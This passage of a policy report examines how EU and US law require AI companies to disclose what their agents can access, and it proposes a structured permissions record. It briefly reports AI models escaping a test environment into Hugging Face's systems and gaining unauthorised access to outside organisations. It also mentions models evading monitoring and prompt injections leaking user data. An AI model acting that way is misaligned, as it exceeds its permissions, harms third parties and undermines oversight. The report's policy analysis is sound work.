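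The notice required by Article 50 doesn't have to say what the AI system can access. A person who reads "You are chatting with an AI" can't tell whether the AI can open their email. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, but they are meant to help people recognise AI, according to Piñeiro (2026), *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

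The rule is more useful to the people an agent contacts. If an agent emails a restaurant to ask about a table, the owner may be entitled to know that no person wrote the message. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that transparency duties for agents extend beyond the direct user, for instance to the audience when an agent posts on social media. It also says that identifying and notifying everyone affected by an agent with many tools is hard. Article 50 protects natural persons, so it probably doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a shop's website. Article 50 would therefore do little to support Amazon's complaint that Comet and Muse concealed what they were.

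### High-risk systems

The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Access alone doesn't make a system high-risk, so an agent that can read someone's email and shop with their card normally won't qualify, while a CV sorter with no internet connection can. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

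The provider of a high-risk system must write instructions for the deployer and a more detailed technical file. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's purpose, capabilities, limits and known risks, and how people should oversee it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical file, including how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, such as other AI systems. That requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring a list of a product's affordances. The provider keeps the file for ten years and must show it to authorities that ask for it, and in some cases to an outside assessor before launch, but customers have no right to see it.

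The public database will be more open than the technical file. Most providers of high-risk systems will have to upload their instructions for use, except in areas such as policing and migration. Someone whose job application goes through a high-risk system could read much of what the provider told the employer about it. But the database has no field for tools or permission scopes, so readers will find these only if the provider included them in the instructions.

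The Omnibus also removed some information from the database. A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk even though it works in a listed field such as recruitment, perhaps because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system and state which exemption it used, but no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The EU considered the shorter entry more proportionate for systems without significant risk. The provider must still document its reasoning for national authorities, but a journalist who doubts the decision won't find that reasoning in the database.

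A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

A customer can also turn a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system. A business that sets up an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to write the technical file itself. It will then need information from the agent's original developer. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires that developer to hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which gives developers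 a reason to include one.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 requires two sets of documentation for each general-purpose model. The set for the AI Office covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its architecture, number of parameters and licence, according to DATUREX's *Annex XI*, a copy of the legal text. It also includes details of training, computing power and energy use.

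The other set is for "downstream providers", companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires this set to describe how the model interacts, or can be used to interact, with hardware and software outside it. A travel company building a booking agent could use this description to help connect the model to its reservation system.

This documentation doesn't describe a finished agent, so, like a model's system card, it doesn't show which network default applies in ChatGPT Work or Codex. The legal definition of a downstream provider also includes a company that builds on its own model, so for Dots, OpenAI receives its own documentation. Other businesses that use the model through the API should get the information about the model, but that information wouldn't have to include the permissions OpenAI gave to Dots.

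Article 53 requires only one substantial public document, a summary of the content used to train the model. The summary can help an author find out whether a developer used certain collections of books, but it does not cover what the model can access after release.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The Act leaves a lot of detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it to show how they will meet their duties under the Act, or comply in another way. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies.

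Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it was bound by the Act but not by the commitments below.

The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting each model. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* reproduces it, marking each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Companies give downstream providers the items meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary at the time. The AI Office therefore doesn't automatically hold a completed form for every model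 on sale.

The safety and security chapter comes much closer to addressing access. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Signatories must look for sources of systemic risk in a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances. The Code's list of affordances and related risk sources includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the degree of human oversight, and the number of users. This list resembles Apollo Research's framework, which also includes the number of people a system reaches.

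Before releasing such a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances, how people are expected to use it, and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes the system prompt. The company must update the report if that justification no longer holds, and the Code lists access to additional tools as one possible reason. For its most capable models, a company must generally send an update at least every six months.

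In principle, the AI Office learns more about affordances than readers of most system cards do. But the report concerns systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. If an email connector leaked one person's medical results, the harm could be serious for that person without being systemic, so a company could reasonably leave the connector's exact permission scope out of the report.

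Signatories must also publish a summary of the report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary outlines the risk assessment and the safeguards. Companies can remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require the summary to list the model's affordances, so a developer could meet this commitment with a system card that has the same gaps as the Dots appendix.

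### An agent with a browser, memory and an email connector

Suppose Jonas, who lives in Vienna, is thinking of paying for a personal agent with a browser, persistent memory and an email connector. The company that sells it has signed the Code and also trained the model, which counts as posing systemic risk. The agent books tables and answers routine messages, so it isn't high-risk. Before he connects his inbox, Jonas wants to know whether the agent can send email without asking, what it will keep, and where it can send his data.

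| Information | Jonas | An independent researcher | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| That he is dealing with an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of the training content | Yes, it is public | Yes, it is public | Yes |
| Documentation of the model | Only if the company publishes it | Only if the company publishes it | Yes, on request |
| Report on systemic risks | A summary, where the Code requires one | A summary, where the Code requires one | Yes, in full |
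| List of the agent's tools and permissions | No right under the Act | No right under the Act | Only if it asks, and needs the list to enforce the Act |
| Personal data the agent has stored | His own, under the GDPR | Their own, or volunteers' with permission | Normally a matter for data protection authorities |
| Access to the agent for testing | As a customer | As a customer | Yes, by order |

The Act doesn't require the company to answer any of Jonas's questions. The company's help pages may answer them, as OpenAI's do for some features, but that would be because other laws require it or the company chooses to.

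A researcher is in much the same position as Jonas, but with more skill at testing. The Act gives independent researchers no general right to documentation or special access. They could ask the Commission for the file under the EU's freedom of information rules, but those rules protect commercial interests, so the Commission would probably refuse. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to help it, and it has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists. These experts might see far more, but couldn't publish the confidential parts.

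The AI Office could get the most information, partly because of the Omnibus. When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office supervises both. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, order it to keep documents, and demand access to the agent and an explanation of how it works. However, these powers are for enforcing the Act, which imposes few duties on the company for an agent like this one. The AI Office could check whether the agent tells people it is an AI, or whether it manipulates them in a prohibited way. It could also ask about tools when it assesses the model's systemic risk. But the company doesn't have to send the AI Office a list of the agent's permissions at launch, or report each time the browser gains a new power.

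If the company had bought its model from someone else, a national authority would normally supervise the agent. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The companies might also lack information. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the information gaps between the model's maker, the product's maker and the business that uses the product. For example, the model's maker may know how often prompt injections succeed, while only the product's maker knows that the agent can read an inbox.

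Jonas can complain to the AI Office if he thinks the company has broken the Act. Any person or organisation with grounds for a complaint can submit one in any official EU language, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. According to PPC Land, complainants have to identify themselves, and only the separate tool for whistleblowers with a professional connection to the provider allows anonymity. A complaint doesn't entitle Jonas to see the company's file. But if the AI Office finds that the agent breaks the Act, or makes the company's promises to fix it binding, the Office must publish the main content of its decision.

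### Rights under the GDPR

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the GDPR is probably more useful to Jonas. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the company to tell him why it processes his personal data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. He can read this in the privacy notice before he subscribes.

Once Jonas has used the agent, Article 15 lets him request a copy of the personal data the company holds about him. The company normally has one month to reply and can't charge for a first copy. ChatGPT's memory summary may omit things the system remembers, but an access request covers the personal data themselves, so in principle the reply should include what the summary leaves out, as well as data in working copies of files. Jonas can also ask who received his data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a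 person who asks is normally entitled to the names of the actual recipients.

These rights cover what has happened to personal data, not everything that could happen to it. If the agent can send email without asking but has never done so, the reply to Jonas's request need not mention that ability. A privacy notice can name "service providers" as recipients without explaining that hidden instructions on a web page might get the agent to send data elsewhere. Jonas also can't tell whether the reply is complete. A data protection authority can investigate, but it would need a reason to start.

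The people who write to Jonas also have GDPR rights, even if they have never heard of the agent. They probably won't learn about it, because a company that gets personal data from someone else can skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, and the GDPR doesn't apply to Jonas's own purely personal activities. A friend who suspects that the company has their messages can send it an access request, but may have trouble proving which messages are theirs.

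Researchers can use the same right on a larger scale by asking volunteers to request their data and share the replies. Comparing 50 replies might reveal a kind of stored data that the company's help pages don't mention. A change the Commission proposed in November 2025 could make this harder by letting companies refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal was part of a package that also covers the ePrivacy rules on which Hanff based his complaint about Claude Desktop. In August 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the changes to the GDPR and ePrivacy rules were still under negotiation.

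### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand information and, if this isn't enough, evaluate a model directly, including by accessing its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for refusing to cooperate with the AI Office or misleading it (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

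The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found the earlier supervision very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

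Agents became a more specific concern because of incidents during the summer. OpenAI's models had escaped into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The AI Office then asked both companies for information because it judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

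It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that its duties hadn't begun. The AI Office could reply that the exclusion makes little sense once the model has entered someone else's computers, or that the same model was already on sale.

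*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern failures of containment, not the ordinary permissions of products such as Dots. Guidance on agents may take longer. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, was still discussing agents as one possible subject for future advice.

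### Why the documentation is confidential

The Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, and the Code repeats this for the documentation form. It gives intellectual property, trade secrets and security as reasons. These are good reasons to withhold some of the material. A competitor could learn a lot from a model's architecture and training methods, and an attacker could use a detailed account of its safeguards. Companies may also be more candid about a weakness if they expect only the AI Office to read about it.

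Much of what Jonas wants to know is less sensitive. Any customer can see on a permission screen whether an agent may send email, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to keep that from someone who hasn't subscribed yet.

Critics also doubt that regulators can tell whether confidential documentation is accurate. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that publishing the model documentation is optional and asks how the authorities will ensure that a model works as documented. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

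OpenAI could have given the AI Office the same mistaken assurance about ChatGPT's code environment that it gave users, and the threat of a fine wouldn't have exposed an honest mistake. To find the flaw, the AI Office would have needed to test the product, as Check Point Research did. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

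## California, New York and US consumer protection law

The United States has no national law like the AI Act. A company's duties to disclose what its AI products can access come mainly from state laws on the most powerful models and from older rules against deceiving customers. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

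### What California requires when a company releases a model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did.

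A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The table lists everything the report must contain, based on the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Required item | Which developers | Would it reveal a product's access? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | All | No |
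| A way for people to contact the developer | All | No, though a customer could ask |
| Release date | All | No |
| Supported languages | All | No |
| Types of output, such as text or images | All | Hardly |
| Intended uses | All | Perhaps a hint, such as "browsing the web" |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | All | Perhaps, if they rule out some use of a tool |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large | Only if the assessments involved tools |
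| Summary of the results | Large | Only if the assessments involved tools |
| How far outside evaluators took part | Large | No |
| Other steps taken under the developer's safety framework | Large | Only if a step limits access |

None of the 11 items is a list of tools or covers network access, memory, connected accounts or permission scopes. A developer that lists "office work" as an intended use has met the requirement, even if readers can't tell whether the product sends email without the user's approval. The developer can put the report in its system card, so a card that describes only the model would comply.

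Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Internet access matters to both, so a careful company would probably discuss it in its framework.

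SB 53's rule on omissions is good because it lets readers know when something is missing. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. By contrast, OpenAI's data analysis page omits the download tool without any notice that something was left out.

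### What goes to the state in confidence

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives information that the public doesn't see. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for both kinds of filing and for incident reports from the public.

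The state's public records law doesn't apply to these filings. Legislators considered making the assessments of internal use public but removed that requirement before the final vote, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. The report may show how many incidents occurred, but probably not which products were involved or what they could access.

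The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by loss of control or by stolen model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The leak that Check Point Research demonstrated in ChatGPT's code environment would not qualify. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, even the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell short of the reporting threshold.

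OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would be a sensible change, but it wouldn't tell customers what a product on sale can do. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, said that California would need to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

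### The first accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

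California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small relative to OpenAI's revenue.

The dispute was about safeguards rather than access, but it shows how SB 53 could apply to access. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published a framework that the law required it to follow. If a developer promised in its framework to announce any expansion of its products' network access, breaking that promise could also bring a penalty. A developer that makes no such promise cannot break it, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

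SB 53 also prohibits some false statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's mistaken assurance about its code environment would probably fall outside this rule, both because of its subject and because of the exemption.

### New York's RAISE Act

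Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced most of it, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act close to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million.

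The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same 11 items in a developer's transparency report. It adds nothing about tools, memory or connected accounts. Its main additions help the state supervise companies:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The definition of an incident is the same.
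- Large developers must file a "disclosure statement" with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Despite the name, it covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and nothing about its products.
- The office can consider additional requirements to report or publish information if it decides that they would improve safety and transparency.

The last of these could matter most for access. A rule requiring developers to publish which tools a frontier model has in each of their products would fit the Act's purpose reasonably well, since a model that can reach the internet can do more damage than one that can't. A rule about the exact permissions of an email connector would be harder to justify under a law on catastrophic risk. The Act's examples cover information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office, so legislators don't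 seem to have had product permissions in mind.

New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The unit will also cover data privacy, digital scams and cybersecurity (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026). An undisclosed permission in an AI product is more likely to come up in that work than in a RAISE Act filing.

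### False statements and silence

Consumer protection law applies to whatever companies choose to tell customers about any product, however small the model, but it generally doesn't list facts they must publish. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general can usually enforce.

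The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, so the test is stricter than SB 53's rule on false statements, which excuses reasonable mistakes.

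Silence is harder for the FTC to challenge. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC reasoned that saying nothing at all isn't normally deceptive, because no seller can disclose every fact a buyer might want. A half-truth can be deceptive because it says enough to give customers a false impression. The FTC can still treat silence as unfair if the silence causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It found International Harvester's failure to warn drivers unfair under this test.

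The FTC's 2009 settlement with the retailer Sears shows how a half-truth about software can break the law. Sears paid customers $10 to install "research" software, telling them it would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC, the software also collected information from secure sessions on other companies' sites, including bank statements, prescription records and the subject lines of emails. Sears had disclosed all this, but only in a long licence agreement at the end of the sign-up process.

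The FTC alleged that this was deceptive because the full extent of the tracking would have mattered to people deciding whether to install the software. Sears agreed to stop collecting the data and destroy what it had. If it offered tracking software again, it would have to explain before installation, separately from any licence agreement, what data the software would monitor, record or send. People need similar information before connecting an inbox to an agent, but the order bound only Sears.

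A disclosure in an obscure place may therefore not be enough. That could be a problem for OpenAI, which disclosed ChatGPT's file downloads mainly in its material on Lockdown Mode. But a case against OpenAI would be weaker than the one against Sears, because downloading a public file is much less intrusive than copying a bank statement.

Claude Desktop's browser files raise the question of whether installing them was unfair. In 2020, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of secretly installing a small web server on users' Macs through an update. The server bypassed a warning in the Safari browser and stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom. The FTC called this unfair, and Zoom settled. Claude Desktop also installed something that users hadn't requested and couldn't easily keep off their machines. But it used the method that browsers provide for this purpose, and nobody has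 shown that it harmed anyone, so an unfairness case would be difficult.

The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first violation of Section 5, and Sears didn't pay one. State consumer protection laws often allow penalties for a first violation. Many also let customers sue, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

### Recent cases about AI products

The FTC has applied the deception rule to AI products, but mostly to claims about how well they work. In 2025, it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. A claim about access can be just as easy to disprove. If a company says its agent can't send email, a tester can disprove that by getting it to send one.

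Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful, and that the claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's page on parental controls in its first footnote, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, much of the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public messages about safety with what happened to users. The suit seems to be about safety, especially children's, rather than hidden permissions, but a plaintiff could build a case about access in the same way, by comparing a help page with a test of the product.

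On 3 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states warned OpenAI by letter that it "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop the kind of evaluation that had led to the intrusion. The letter didn't start a lawsuit or identify a particular false statement to customers. But the records to be preserved include those on OpenAI's public statements about the intrusion, which would be useful in a deception case. These states could start asking questions within days, even though the incident hadn't triggered SB 53.

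### Federal preemption and NIST's work on agents

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then turned to an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with this goal, with the Justice Department taking the cases to court, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

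An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to do that. By the summer of 2026, it was promoting federal legislation to replace state AI laws, according to Pozza and colleagues. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was working through the same questions as California. New York was still setting up its enforcement that month. At the start of December 2026, California's law was in effect and New York's was due to take effect within weeks.

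The 2025 order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard could help people who use agents if it covered products and their permissions. If it copied SB 53's list and overrode state laws, customers would learn no more than they do now, and New York could no longer add to the list. General laws against deception would be more likely to survive because they don't single out AI, but that would depend on how Congress worded the override.

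In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents. In February, it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Another NIST centre proposed a project on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. This work could help banks and shops recognise agents and check what their users have authorised them to do.

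NIST's standards are normally voluntary, so they wouldn't oblige OpenAI or Meta to publish anything. But the state laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards. If NIST wrote a standard format for recording an agent's permissions, developers might have to explain how they use it in managing catastrophic risks, though they wouldn't have to give customers the completed record.

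### A chatbot that gains open internet access

Suppose a large developer sells a chatbot that runs code offline. The company then lets every subscriber's chatbot run code that can contact any website, without retraining the model or announcing the change. OpenAI similarly gave ChatGPT's container new abilities without a release note. If a clinic manager uploads a list of patients after the change, a prompt injection could send the list to a stranger.

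| Law | Must the company publish anything? | What the manager would learn |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: transparency report | Probably not, since the model is the same | Nothing |
| SB 53: safety framework | Only if the company materially changes the framework, or has promised an announcement in it | Perhaps that the company has reassessed the risk |
| California's law on training data | Probably | What data the company used for training |
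| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not, unless New York adds a rule | Nothing |
| FTC Act and state deception laws | No general duty, but what the company tells customers must be true | That the code is online, if the company corrects an old statement |

A court would probably find that SB 53 does not treat the software around a trained network as part of the model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which suggests that the other software is separate. But the law also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the surrounding software. On that reading, giving a model internet access might substantially modify it, and SB 53 would then apply.

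The company partly controls whether a major change in tools requires a new report, because its framework must explain when it considers a model modified enough to need one. If the framework counts such a change, the company would have to follow that rule, but the new report would still contain only the 11 items.

California's older law on training data has a more suitable trigger. According to CalMatters' summary, it applies when a developer substantially modifies a generative AI "system or service". Adding open internet access probably qualifies, because it changes what the chatbot can do. But the law only requires the developer to document the data used to train the system, and that data hasn't changed. The manager might find an up-to-date page on the company's website that lists books and web text as training data but doesn't mention the open internet access.

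The result under consumer protection law depends on what the company had said earlier. If it still tells customers on its help page on Wednesday that code "cannot access the internet", the statement is false and matters to anyone uploading private files. The FTC or a state would then have a strong case. If the company describes only a "secure environment", a regulator could call that a half-truth, but the company would reply that the environment has other protections. If the company never described the network, the regulator would probably have to argue that the change was unfair, and would need evidence of likely harm.

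The company could also delete the sentence on Monday night. Its page would then be accurate, but a manager who had read it in the spring would have no reason to check it again. The FTC has objected to such quiet changes in privacy policies, and in 2024 it warned AI companies that secretly loosening their terms on using customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. It might apply that reasoning to network access, though a help page is a weaker promise than a privacy policy.

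A company that publishes an exact limit takes on a legal risk each time its engineers change the product, because the change could make the published limit inaccurate. A competitor with a vague help page takes on much less risk. The law therefore gives companies little reason to be specific, even though it protects the clinic manager best when they are.

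## Proposals for a standard public list of an agent's powers

Neither EU nor US law requires companies to publish a list of what their agents can access, and no agreed format for such a list exists. Researchers have begun to propose formats. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) presents one of the most detailed, a structured record of what a deployed agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and of the logs it leaves.

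### What AgentRiskBOM records

A bill of materials (BOM) is a manufacturer's list of parts. Many software companies keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages inside a program. When someone finds a flaw in a package, customers can check the list to see whether they are affected. Similar lists exist for AI models and their training data.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) might show that an agent contains a browser library, but not whether the agent can send email without asking. AgentRiskBOM adds this information and links to the existing lists for the rest. Its ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity, model, instructions, tools, memory and data, running environment, autonomy, dealings with other agents, logs, and the origin of the record. Developers can mark a field "unknown" or "not applicable", which makes the record easier to complete but also lets them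 avoid awkward disclosures.

Dutta and Moharir designed the format for security reviewers, engineers and incident investigators. A public version would need plainer language, but most of the fields would also be useful to customers.

### An email assistant that gains permission to send

Suppose a small company sells an email assistant called Mailhand. Version 1.4 reads a user's mail and drafts replies, and version 1.5 can also send them. A simplified record might look like this:

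| Field group | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sorts mail and drafts replies | Sorts mail, drafts replies and sends them |
| Model | Bought from another company, with a link to its record | No change |
| Instructions | Fingerprint of the current text | New fingerprint |
| Tools and credentials | Search mail, read mail, save draft. The token covers reading and drafting. | Adds "send mail". The token also covers sending. |
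| Memory and data | Private email. Keeps notes on contacts for 90 days. | No change |
| Running environment | No browser or code. Connects only to the email service. | No change |
| Autonomy | The user sends every message | Sends by itself to people the user has written to before, and asks about anyone else |
| Other agents | None | No change |
| Logs | Tool calls, kept for 30 days | Adds approvals and sent messages |
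| Origin of the record | Date and signature | New date and signature |

In version 1.4, a malicious email could at worst get Mailhand to write a bad draft, which the user would probably notice. Version 1.5 has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The approval rule helps, but it doesn't stop a leak to an attacker who has taken over the account of one of the user's friends.

Listing credentials as well as tools is useful because some email services might offer a single permission for both drafting and sending. In that case, version 1.4 would already have held a token that allowed sending, even though it had no tool for sending.

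### How Dutta and Moharir tested the format

Dutta and Moharir filled in AgentRiskBOM records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They used 52 scenarios in 14 categories, such as missing approvals and leaks from memory, to check whether a reviewer could tell from a record that a risk applied. The records had the necessary fields for all the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for lists of software packages and 20.9% for lists about AI models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Dutta and Moharir chose the categories and designed their fields to cover them, but it shows that companies can't simply reuse their existing lists.

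Next, they made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software found every change and identified its type. This was a fairly easy test, because the software only had to compare two versions of a structured file. If Mailhand's engineers added the "send" tool and nobody updated the record, the software would miss the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

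They also gave each agent an overall risk score. A second scoring method ranked the agents in a similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave them the same risk label as the first method only 46% of the time. A public list would therefore do better to state the facts about each agent than to rate its risk as "moderate" or "high".

Other researchers have proposed overlapping formats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would list the permissions of each MCP server (a program that offers tools through MCP), but includes no working version. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each skill's declared permissions in CycloneDX, a format that companies already use for software inventories. Customers can't easily compare agents until developers settle on one format.

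### What MCP and Agent2Agent already declare

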